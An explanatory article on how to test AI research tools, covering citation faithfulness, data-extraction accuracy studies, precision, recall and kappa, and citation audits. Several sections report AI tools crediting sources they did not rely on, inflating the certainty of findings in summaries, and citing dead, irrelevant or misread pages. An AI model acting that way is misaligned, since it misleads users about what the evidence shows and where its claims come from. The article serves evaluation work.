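# How to test whether an AI research tool reads sources and draws conclusions as an expert would

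## What does it mean to read and infer as an expert would?

An AI research tool is a system that finds or receives documents and returns a summary, a data table or a cited report. Commercial examples include OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit. People use them for work that would otherwise take a specialist days or weeks, such as finding out whether a drug works and how good the evidence is. The output usually looks like a specialist's, with references after the sentences and caveats in plausible places. This is weak evidence of careful reading, because the underlying language model can often produce a fluent and correct answer from its training, without opening a single document.

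A test of careful reading needs an account of what careful reading involves, and health research has an unusually explicit one. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which fix a question in advance, look for all the research that bears on it and combine the results. Its *Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews* (Cochrane, 2023) lists what reviewers must do at each stage. These rules are a useful yardstick, although reviewers sometimes fall short of them and an expert on case law or alloys would follow different ones.

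### From search to citation

Research tools differ in many details, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, finds them converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal tool with three actions. It can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. It can also open one of the addresses to get the page's content, or stop. The model chooses the next action after each result, and nothing forces it to open a page before it answers. Cochrane's reviewers have much less freedom to stop early. They plan the search beforehand, cover several named databases, trial registers and the reference lists of the studies they find, and run the search again within the twelve months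 before publication. They do this to catch studies that are easy to miss, because the easy-to-find ones may be a biased sample.

The next step is to select which studies to read. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a tool that research groups can run on their own machines. It retrieves roughly 100 candidates, picks 25 to 30 to read in full, and makes about 35 calls to a model over the entire run. The designers fixed these limits in advance, which makes the cost predictable but also means that a question with 60 relevant studies gets about as much reading as one with 30. At Cochrane, at least two people independently judge whether each study meets criteria the team wrote beforehand, using the full text where possible.

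Then software has to convert each file into text. This step is easy to forget because human readers have no real equivalent. The conversion may separate a number in a table from its column heading, omit a figure, or return nothing because a site blocks automated access. Sometimes a second model also processes the page before the tool reads it. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which GPT-5-mini summarises each web page before the tool under test sees it, to reduce costs. The tool then reads only the summary, even if its citation suggests that it read the page itself. *MuninAI* is designed to address part of this problem by recording whether the tool had the full text, the abstract or only a snippet for each citation.

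In extraction, the tool pulls out the data it needs, such as the number of participants, their ages, the dose they received and their outcomes. Cochrane's reviewers use a form they have already tested, and two of them extract the outcome data separately, then resolve any disagreements. They look for retractions and corrections. They also compare the size and direction of each effect in their review with the original study, because a minus sign is easily lost in copying.

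Synthesis means drawing one conclusion from several sources, weighing their quality and their conflicts. A tool typically does this by giving a model its accumulated notes and asking for a report. Yu and colleagues list characteristic errors at this step, such as overlooking contradictions, relying too heavily on sources found early, and filling gaps from the model's memory. Experts follow a slower procedure, in which two people judge how likely each result is to be biased. The team then rates its certainty in the whole body of evidence with GRADE, a system that Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations use. Several well-run randomised trials earn a "high" rating. The rating drops if the trials are prone to bias, disagree, studied somewhat different people or treatments from those in the question, or are too small to give a precise answer. It also drops if unpublished studies are probably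 missing.

Several model instances often share the work of writing and citing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) describes a common division of labour in open-source tools: a searcher compresses what it finds, a researcher turns that into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The paper compares this to a game of telephone, because each hand-over can lose a fact or its citation. The instance that writes the final report may therefore cite a document it has never seen. Cochrane's reviewers, by contrast, must record where the information for each judgement of bias came from and justify each certainty rating, so that a reader can retrace how they reached it.

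### Four questions about one answer

Call any single checkable statement in a tool's output a claim. People who ask whether a claim is "right" may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Is the claim true?
2. Does the cited source support it? That is, would a careful reader of the source agree that the source states it?
3. Did the tool rely on that source? If the source had stated something else, would the answer have changed? (This property is source dependence.)
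4. Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence, including whatever the tool left out?

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its cited source supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other states only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The claim is true, but the second document doesn't support it. A false claim can also have a sound citation, if the tool accurately reports a document that is mistaken. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic citation scores, makes the same distinction and traces it to work from 2023.

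It is harder to tell whether the model relied on a source. Suppose it cites only the document that does name Berlin as the capital. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then searched for a page that agreed. The output would be the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) names the two ways a tool's account of its own sources can be wrong, which are leaving out a source that influenced the answer and crediting one that had no influence.

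An AI tool can often answer correctly without relying on the evidence it is given. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents questions about biological datasets. They also altered copies of the data, removing the evidence for the answer in some and reversing it in others. On questions about single-cell data, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate with the original data and 83% accurate with no data. When Zhang and Li credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence, accuracy fell to 41%. The agents analysed data files, not papers, but the same problem arises wherever a model may already know the answer.

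A tool can also rely on a source but misreport it, which passes the third question and fails the second. A report can consist entirely of true, supported claims that the tool took from its sources and still reach a bad conclusion because half the relevant studies are missing. Even a conclusion that follows from everything available may be false if the available studies are misleading. Users normally care about the first question, but they use a tool because they can't easily answer it themselves. It is the question they are least able to check, so most testing uses the other three.

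### An invented example

Suppose a user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65. The tool answers that it does. It cites a randomised trial in people aged 40 to 60, which found a clear reduction, and a review that only repeats that trial's result. It omits a small trial in people over 75, which was inconclusive because its result was compatible with both a useful effect and no effect.

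The mismatch in ages is a failure on the second question. The trial supports a claim about people aged 40 to 60, but the tool cited it for a claim about people over 65. An expert wouldn't necessarily reject the trial. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of evidence indirect. Without data on elderly people, reviewers have to argue from biology or from similar conditions that the effect carries over, which is less secure than observing it. The guidance also says that age differences found in an ordinary search usually don't justify a lower certainty rating, because treatments seldom work very differently across age groups. So an expert might believe the tool's claim, but would present it as an inference from younger people, whereas the tool presented it as something the trial had found.

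The repeated trial bears on the fourth question, because the two citations look like two sources in agreement but rest on one experiment. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) insist that reviewers count studies, not reports of studies. This can be difficult, since two reports of one trial may share no authors and never mention each other. Reviewers match them by comparing registration numbers, locations, dates and numbers of participants. Someone who checked the tool's citations one at a time would find that the review does report the reduction, and would probably not notice the double counting.

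The omitted trial also concerns the fourth question. Checking the citations can't reveal the omission, because the tool didn't cite the trial. Although adding such a small trial would barely change an average, it is the only direct evidence about people over 75. A responsible answer would therefore say that the drug lowers blood pressure in people aged 40 to 60 and probably does in older people, but that the one trial in the oldest group was too small to settle the question. A reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the search missed this trial, the selection step rejected it or the synthesis ignored it.

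None of these faults shows that the claim is false. The drug may work well at 80, so the first question stays open. The third also stays open, because the tool may have drawn its answer from the cited trial or from what the model learned in training about similar drugs. A tester could find out which by giving the tool a copy of the trial altered to show that the drug failed, and checking whether the answer changed.

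### The same conclusions, or the same reasons

"As an expert would" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the tool reaches the conclusions an expert would reach from the same material, or that it also reaches them for the same reasons. A tool that concluded "probably yes" about the blood-pressure drug because most such drugs work would match the expert only in the first sense.

Scores for final answers measure the first sense and can hide differences in the second. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives a small example. It tested whether models could spot falsified definitions, and GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on, but some rested on mistakes with reasoning off.

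*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules or identifying unknown ions. A model labeled each step of the recorded reasoning as a hypothesis, a piece of evidence, a test, a change of belief and so on. In 68% of the records, an agent gathered a result and then carried on without using it. In 71%, it never revised a belief. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks were laboratory tasks, so these rates shouldn't be applied to today's research tools. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of records) in routine workflow tasks, which were also the ones they solved most reliably when the task was narrow. They could therefore use evidence poorly and still get the right result when the steps were clear. They performed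 much worse on open-ended problems, where the evidence has to guide what to do next.

When someone can check a tool's answers, it seems fair to judge the tool by its conclusions alone. Experts' own explanations are not always an accurate record of how they made up their minds, and a tool might reach a sound conclusion by a route no person would take. The reasons matter more for a new question, because nobody has the answer yet and past agreement with experts is reassuring only if whatever produced it still works. For example, a model that has memorised the published reviews will agree with experts only until the evidence changes.

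A tool can also meet the second sense without thinking like a person, as long as its conclusions respond to the considerations that would influence an expert: the ages in the trial, the double counting, and the small study in the oldest group. Testers can change one of these and see how the tool responds. They need to judge the response carefully, because an expert who read a trial that contradicted decades of evidence might reasonably doubt the trial. But it would be hard to defend citing the trial as support for the opposite of what it found, or ignoring the conflict without mentioning it.

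### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Most tests of these tools use a few standard measures. Precision is the share of the tool's output that is correct. Recall is the share of what the tool should have produced that it did produce. Both need a reference standard, a set of answers that the testers treat as correct. Suppose the reference standard is an expert review with 12 findings. A tool makes 8 claims, and 6 of them each match a different finding. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/12, or 0.5.

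F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.6 in this case. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool can't score well by offering only a single safe finding. Such a tool would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.08. Their ordinary average would be 0.54, but F1 would be 0.15.

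Testers can adapt the definitions. Jung and colleagues split the conclusions of a tool and of a Cochrane review into single facts. For precision, they multiply the share of the tool's facts that the review supports by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review contradicted one of the 8 claims above, precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.66. Two limits are worth keeping in mind. A true claim that happens to be absent from the reference standard counts against the tool. And every fact has the same weight, so a missing "in people aged 40 to 60" costs no more than a missing detail about dosage. (Precision and recall for citations are a separate pair of measures, which count citations and the claims that need them.)

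Somebody has to decide whether each claim matches, and two raters will not always agree. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Say that two raters each label 100 claims as supported or not:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 claims, or 75%. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random at those rates. Both would say yes on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of claims and both would say no on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

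kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Percentages alone can mislead because they include agreement by chance. Two medical experts in Jung and colleagues' study agreed on 69% of their precision labels, a lower share than the raters in the table, but their kappa was higher, at 0.519. They had three labels to choose from (supported, contradicted, not supported) and would have agreed by chance about 36% of the time.

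Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. If both raters say yes to 90 claims out of 100, and each says yes to 5 more that the other rejects, they agree on 90% of the claims. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. For this reason Jung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a related measure that is less distorted by unbalanced labels. Neither measure can detect an error that both raters share.

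## Does the tool extract correctly what a single document says?

A research tool's reading is easiest to test one document at a time, because the tester doesn't have to judge the tool's search or how it weighs conflicting sources. The tester can give the tool a paper, ask how many people took part in the study, and check the answer against the text. If the answer is wrong, the language model may have misread the paper, or it may never have received the part that contains the right answer.

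### From the page to the text

A PDF mostly stores characters and where to print them. It often doesn't record which row and column a number belongs to, so the conversion software has to infer this from the layout. If the software misplaces a column heading, the placebo group's result can end up under the drug's name. A superscript footnote mark can merge with the number next to it, turning 45 with footnote 2 into 452. If the footnote itself disappears, the reader may not learn that the column gives standard errors, which are much smaller than standard deviations. Training slides from Cochrane say that most earlier extraction tools had trouble with tables and figures in PDFs.

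Some of the data a reviewer needs may appear only in a paper's figures, tables or supplementary files. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues report in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* that when they tested Elicit, it couldn't extract data from figures or access supplementary files, and it offered table extraction only on its more expensive plans.

Old papers are sometimes scanned images. Lagisz and colleagues left out files that Elicit failed to parse. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, turned scans into text with Adobe Acrobat, checked by eye that the text was readable, and left out scans that were too poor. Leaving out such files is reasonable if the aim is to test the model, but the published accuracy rates then describe papers that convert well. Accuracy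 will probably be lower for someone who uploads a folder of papers from the 1970s.

A tool may also drop the end of a long paper. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, gave OpenAI's o3 model only the first 10,000 characters of each article. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, rebuilt the process and found that this limit kept less than a third of each of the two original research papers they examined. One was cut off partway through the results and the other in the header of the first table.

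Other errors can happen even when the text is perfect. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in children, with separate fields for the number of patients and the number of knees. A tool that confuses the two uses the wrong denominator for the failure rate. A tool can also confuse doses if one paper gives milligrams per day and another gives milligrams per kilogram. Oami and colleagues classify data as "incorrect" if, for example, they come from the wrong population, time point or treatment group. These errors are easy to miss because a checker who searches the PDF for the number will find it.

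### How an extraction test works

The tester first chooses the fields, which are the items the tool must extract, and sets the rules for scoring them. Vivekanantha and colleagues used 48 fields per paper. For a measured quantity, the tool had to give every average and every measure of spread in the paper. For a count, it had to give both the number and the percentage, and an answer with only one counted as "partially correct".

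The test's difficulty depends largely on which fields the tool must fill in. Ishikane and colleagues reported 100% accuracy, despite the missing text, for a model that filled in a file name, a theme, a category, a time, a place, a person field and a short summary. Challener and O'Horo objected that the abstract alone would be enough to fill in every field, and that no field required an effect size or a denominator. A tool could therefore get full marks without being given the results. Challener and O'Horo also found errors in the grading. The grader had marked one participant's summary as accurate, although it said a study started in April when the study's title gives August, and described 309 people as vaccinated when 309 was the size of the case group.

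The trial was also very small. A single specialist judged nine summaries that participants wrote with AI help and 11 that they wrote without it. If the true error rate with AI were 28%, all nine AI-assisted summaries would still be correct about one time in 20.

Next, people extract the same fields to create the reference standard. Two people can work independently, as at Cochrane. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) also describes having one person extract and another verify. In the knee study, two medical students worked separately and settled their differences, and then a surgical resident checked the result.

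Someone then has to judge whether each of the tool's answers matches. Ideally, this adjudicator should be blinded, meaning they don't know whether an answer came from the AI or a person. In the knee study, the same resident graded the models and knew which answers came from them, which could bias borderline decisions in either direction.

Errors also differ in how much they matter. Oami and colleagues call an error in outcome data "major" if it could change the result of a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies), as a wrong number of deaths could, and they call rounding errors "minor". They applied a looser standard to background information, such as who could join the trial, and counted an answer with about 80% of the content as having no error. So a 90% score for background information would not mean the same as a 90% score for outcome data.

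The last precaution is to develop the tool's prompts on one set of papers and test them on another. Lagisz and colleagues revised their prompts for up to five rounds, until the tool got at least seven of eight papers per review right. This worked for 70 of the 90 variables, but when they applied those 70 prompts to eight new papers, only 48 still met the standard. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 43% to 72% by rewriting prompts, but they measured both figures on the same ten papers and acknowledge the risk of overfitting.

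### AI with a human checker against humans alone

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, done with the teams of six systematic reviews that were still in progress. For each study, one group extracted the data in the traditional way. In the other group, a version of Anthropic's Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data first and a person verified it. Blinded adjudicators assessed the results, which covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

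| | AI checked by a human | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. In both groups, precision was nearly perfect but recall was lower, because the most common error was missing an item altogether.

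I wouldn't make much of the two-point lead in accuracy. The published confidence intervals don't overlap, but they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. Items from the same paper tend to be easy or hard together, and there were only 63 papers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The major error rates are too close to tell the methods apart, even using the published intervals. I think AI with a human checker did about as well as people alone, and worked faster. The figures don't show how well Claude would have done without the checker. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar comparison.

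The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the items and disagreed on 22.8%. One method was wrong on 9% of the items and the other on 11%, so errors could explain disagreement on at most 20%, even if the methods never erred on the same item. On at least 2.8% of the items, or about 260, the two methods must therefore have given different answers that both counted as correct.

This can happen when a field leaves room for choice. A paper may give the average age of everyone who joined a trial and of those who finished it, while the field is labelled only "average age". Fields that require judgement leave more room. Mahmoudi and colleagues had two trained researchers extract 60 items from papers that modelled the spread of COVID-19. The researchers initially disagreed on 17 items, of which six concerned plain facts such as the location and 11 concerned how the models represented human behaviour. GPT-4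 also did worse on behaviour, with 15 of 30 items correct, compared with 28 of 30 on the plain facts.

When the tool and a human disagree, the human is sometimes wrong. Mahmoudi and colleagues changed four of their own answers after GPT-4 repeatedly gave different ones, and Lagisz and colleagues corrected eight. A test that counted every disagreement as the tool's error would have marked these correct answers wrong.

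### Independent tests of Elicit

Elicit fills in a table with a row for each paper and a column for each question. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, ran it in August and September 2024 on 20 randomised trials that trained reviewers had already summarised for a nursing website. They sorted Elicit's answers into four categories. "More" meant Elicit gave correct information that the human had left out, and "equal" meant the two matched. "Partially equal" meant some information matched but something important was missing. "Deviating" meant the information was different or wrong.

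| Variable (20 trials each) | More | Equal | Partially equal | Deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Number of participants | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Intervention | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

Only about 4% of the answers were deviating, but 19 of the 20 answers about intervention effects were incomplete, and the effect of the treatment is usually what reviewers most need to know. Bianchi and colleagues point out that Elicit may have selected different details from the human reviewers, and that an incomplete answer isn't necessarily inaccurate. Even so, a reviewer who needs the missing numbers has to open the paper. The extra information in answers classed as "more" can be correct but useless. The team added the "more"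 category during peer review, after the first round of classification.

Lagisz and colleagues tested Elicit more widely, on papers from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. Elicit's answers matched the reference standard 86.6% of the time on the new papers. For some variables, they could also compare two people's answers, which differed on 4 of 208 values (1.9%). Elicit disagreed with the reference standard on 22 of them (10.6%). Some of Elicit's errors were misunderstandings that a trained reviewer would be unlikely to share, such as treating a mention of ethics approval as proof that the study had a registered protocol. The team didn't ask Elicit for the numbers needed to calculate effect sizes, because these are often in tables and figures, so the study doesn't show whether Elicit had improved where Bianchi and colleagues found it weakest.

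It is more informative about repeatability. The team ran the same prompts on the same files from different user accounts. Of 536 values, 476 matched exactly, and some of the rest differed only in wording. The supporting quotations were much less stable. Of these, 200 matched, 248 differed, and in the other 88 cases at least one was missing. After Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default, the team ran everything again in June 2025. Only 412 values matched those from the first run, and accuracy was 82.1%, slightly lower than before, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. Sixty answers had changed from correct to incorrect, and 26 from incorrect to correct. The team had refined its prompts on the older algorithm, which may explain some of the drop. A commercial tool may therefore change enough within a few months that an earlier validation no longer applies.

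### Models from 2025 and 2026

Oami and colleagues published their results in April 2026 but tested models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 82% to 92% of background items and 28% to 81% of outcome items extracted from 36 studies of sepsis treatment had no errors. Most errors were missing or incorrect data, and invented data were fairly uncommon. When asked again weeks later, the same model gave the same outcome data only 45% to 66% of the time.

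Newer models seem to do better on outcomes. In the knee study, Vivekanantha and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both models were fully correct on 96 of 112 outcome fields (86%). The models did worst on the details of the second operation, where both were fully correct on 44 of 64 fields (69%). Over all 384 fields, both were fully correct on 315 (82%). The two studies used different papers and rules, so I can't say how much of the difference is due to the models. The knee study also had only eight papers.

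Vivekanantha and colleagues suggest using two models for a first pass, so that people can check the fields where the models conflict. Their main result is that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their table add up to 339 of 384, or 88%. On 43 fields, both models were incorrect or both were only partially correct. If the two answers look alike on such a field, a reviewer who checks only the conflicts will miss the problem.

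Reading a paper critically is harder than copying from it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus causes breast cancer. It measured how closely three experts agreed, then added a model's answers and checked whether agreement fell. With GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano, it didn't fall significantly. Google's Gemini 2.5 models too readily accepted that a paper had met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The models rarely invented content, but all were weaker at judging a study's methods and noticing contradictions within a paper.

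The result is promising, though the paper's title is a little strong. Failing to find a difference with 24 papers doesn't establish that there is none, and a model's answers are harder to distinguish from the experts' on questions where the experts themselves disagree. Only one trainee created the reference answers for the contradictions, so the study couldn't compare the models' error rate on them with the experts'.

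Tools often leave things out. One remedy, which Spitale and Germani (2026) propose in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, would be for literature tools to report how much information a summary has removed and how easily a reader could recover it.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary can get every number right and still overstate the finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines three ways this happens. A model may turn a finding about the participants in a trial into a statement about patients in general, change the past tense to the present, or turn a result into a recommendation. In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specified doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an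 effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the 26-week period, the doses or the comparison with a placebo.

They had ten models summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained one of the three kinds of broad claim and the original had none. When simply asked to summarise medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 71% of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. When told not to introduce inaccuracies, most models overgeneralised more often. DeepSeek's rate rose to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8%.

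For the full articles, they also compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries of the same papers in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Press officers or journalists might have done worse than the experts.

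The measure is strict, and I think some of what it counts is harmless. If a paper reports that surgery "was associated" with less cancer and a summary says "is associated", few readers would be misled. Under every prompt, the four older models produced exactly as many overgeneralised summaries as summaries that changed past tense to present, so tense may account for much of the total. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't ask whether the broader claim was justified. They used the original text as the standard, which is fair for a tool asked only to summarise.

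No one seems to have directly replicated this result on newer models. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), asked people and models to rate one-sentence findings. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated unqualified claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as more widely applicable and more credible than people did. This fits with the earlier result, but a model could rate such claims badly and still write careful summaries.

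The closest newer evidence is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how five models rewrote single sentences, 397 of them scientific findings. Most were small models, among them GPT-5.4 nano and a version of Claude 4.5. When asked only to paraphrase a finding, they changed how certain it sounded in 38% to 64% of cases. Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the changes in certainty. Its judgements matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did, but people agreed with each other only weakly, so the percentages are approximate.

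Belem and colleagues found that better prompts reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it, a more encouraging result than in 2025, when a prompt asking for accuracy made it worse. They also found that the distortion can build up with repeated paraphrasing. When Claude 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. The same could happen in research tools that pass notes from one model to the next, so a tester should compare the final report with the original paper, not just with the notes from the previous step.

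## Do the cited sources support the claims?

A full report is harder to test than an extraction from one document because the tool may cite forty documents that it chose itself, and the reader sees only sentences followed by links. A citation audit checks whether each linked page supports the claim it is cited for.

Rashkin and colleagues proposed testing attribution by asking whether a reader would accept the claim with the words "according to this source" in front of it. *Enabling large language models to generate text with citations* (Gao et al., 2023) uses a similar test to define citation recall and citation precision so that software can calculate them.

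### The steps of an audit

The auditor begins by splitting the report into claims. A sentence such as "the drug is cheap and well tolerated" contains two, and its citation may support only one. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to do the splitting in an audit of nine public search and research tools. Reports from OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research mode averaged 142 statements, so checking even ten of them would take well over a thousand judgements.

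The auditor then decides which claims need a source, leaving out introductory remarks and, usually, common knowledge. DeepTRACE excludes every statement that doesn't help answer the user's question. This removed about an eighth of the statements in the GPT-5 reports but seven-eighths of those in the Gemini Deep Research reports, leaving only about three statements per Gemini report. If the filter discards real findings, the scores are based on a small and possibly unrepresentative set of statements.

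The next step is to match claims to citations, which can be difficult because one link may follow a whole paragraph. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, wrote software that applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This works well if the research tool took the whole passage from one page, but badly if the passage opens with the tool's own background or reasoning.

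Then the auditor fetches the cited pages. DeepTRACE could not retrieve roughly 15% of the web addresses, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and left those sources out. An auditor could also count them as failures, since the reader can't check them either.

Finally, a person or a language model has to judge whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. DeepTRACE needed about 80,000 of these judgements and used a language model. On a sample of 100, the model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts.

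Here is an invented report with five claims, all of which need a source:

| Claim | Cited sources | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The main trial enrolled 412 adults. | Trial report | The trial report gives this number. |
| Blood pressure fell 9 points more than with a placebo. | Trial report, review | The trial report gives this figure. The review doesn't. |
| The drug costs less than its main rival. | Maker's price list, rival's price list | Each list gives one of the two prices. |
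| One patient in 20 stopped taking it. | None | There is nothing to check. |
| The national guideline makes it the first choice. | National guideline | The guideline makes it the second choice. |

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. The citations support the first three of the five claims, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. The report has six citations. Both citations of the trial report pass, while those of the review and the guideline fail. The two price lists support their claim only when taken together. Gao and colleagues give credit to a citation if the claim would lose its support without it, so both price lists pass and precision is 4/6, or 0.67. An auditor who tested every citation separately would fail both lists, and precision would fall to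 2/6 and recall to 2/5.

A tool can score perfectly on citation precision and badly on citation recall, for example by putting a single correct citation in a long report. Onweller and colleagues' method only examines claims that have a citation, so its results are closer to precision. DeepTRACE reports a different measure, called citation thoroughness. Of all the pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it, this is the share that the tool cited. A tool that cites only one of three listed sources that support a statement scores lower on thoroughness, although its citation recall could be perfect.

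### Missing pages, irrelevant pages and misread pages

Some cited sources don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents and found that 5% to 18% didn't open. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed a link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research mode had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links pointed to pages that had once existed.

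Dead links are probably the easiest kind of citation failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of links that the program confirmed as dead fell below 1% for all three. But the program only checks that a page exists, so a tool could pass by citing any working page.

A real page can also be about the wrong subject. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, gives several examples. In one, a ChatGPT answer about Pope Francis cites the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. Anyone who opens the page will notice the mismatch. Occasionally, a link leads somewhere other than the source the chatbot named, but the page does contain the information. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation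 of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, has a separate category for this.

Citation failures are hardest to notice when the cited page is relevant but doesn't state the claim. Gemini told users that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", and cited the White House. The page is about those tariffs and mentions fentanyl, but it describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A reader who skimmed the page for the word "fentanyl" would think the citation supported the claim.

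In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source for a key claim but misinterprets the source, or if the source doesn't apply. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, rather than *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. The legal publisher LexisNexis had advertised hallucination-free linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard, in the narrow sense that its links lead to real cases, by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

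The standard requires checking legal authority as well as whether the words are on the page. LexisNexis's tool described a Missouri law that made sleeping on state land a misdemeanor and cited a case that discusses the law, but the court in that case struck the law down. A checker that looked only for a matching passage would probably have approved the citation.

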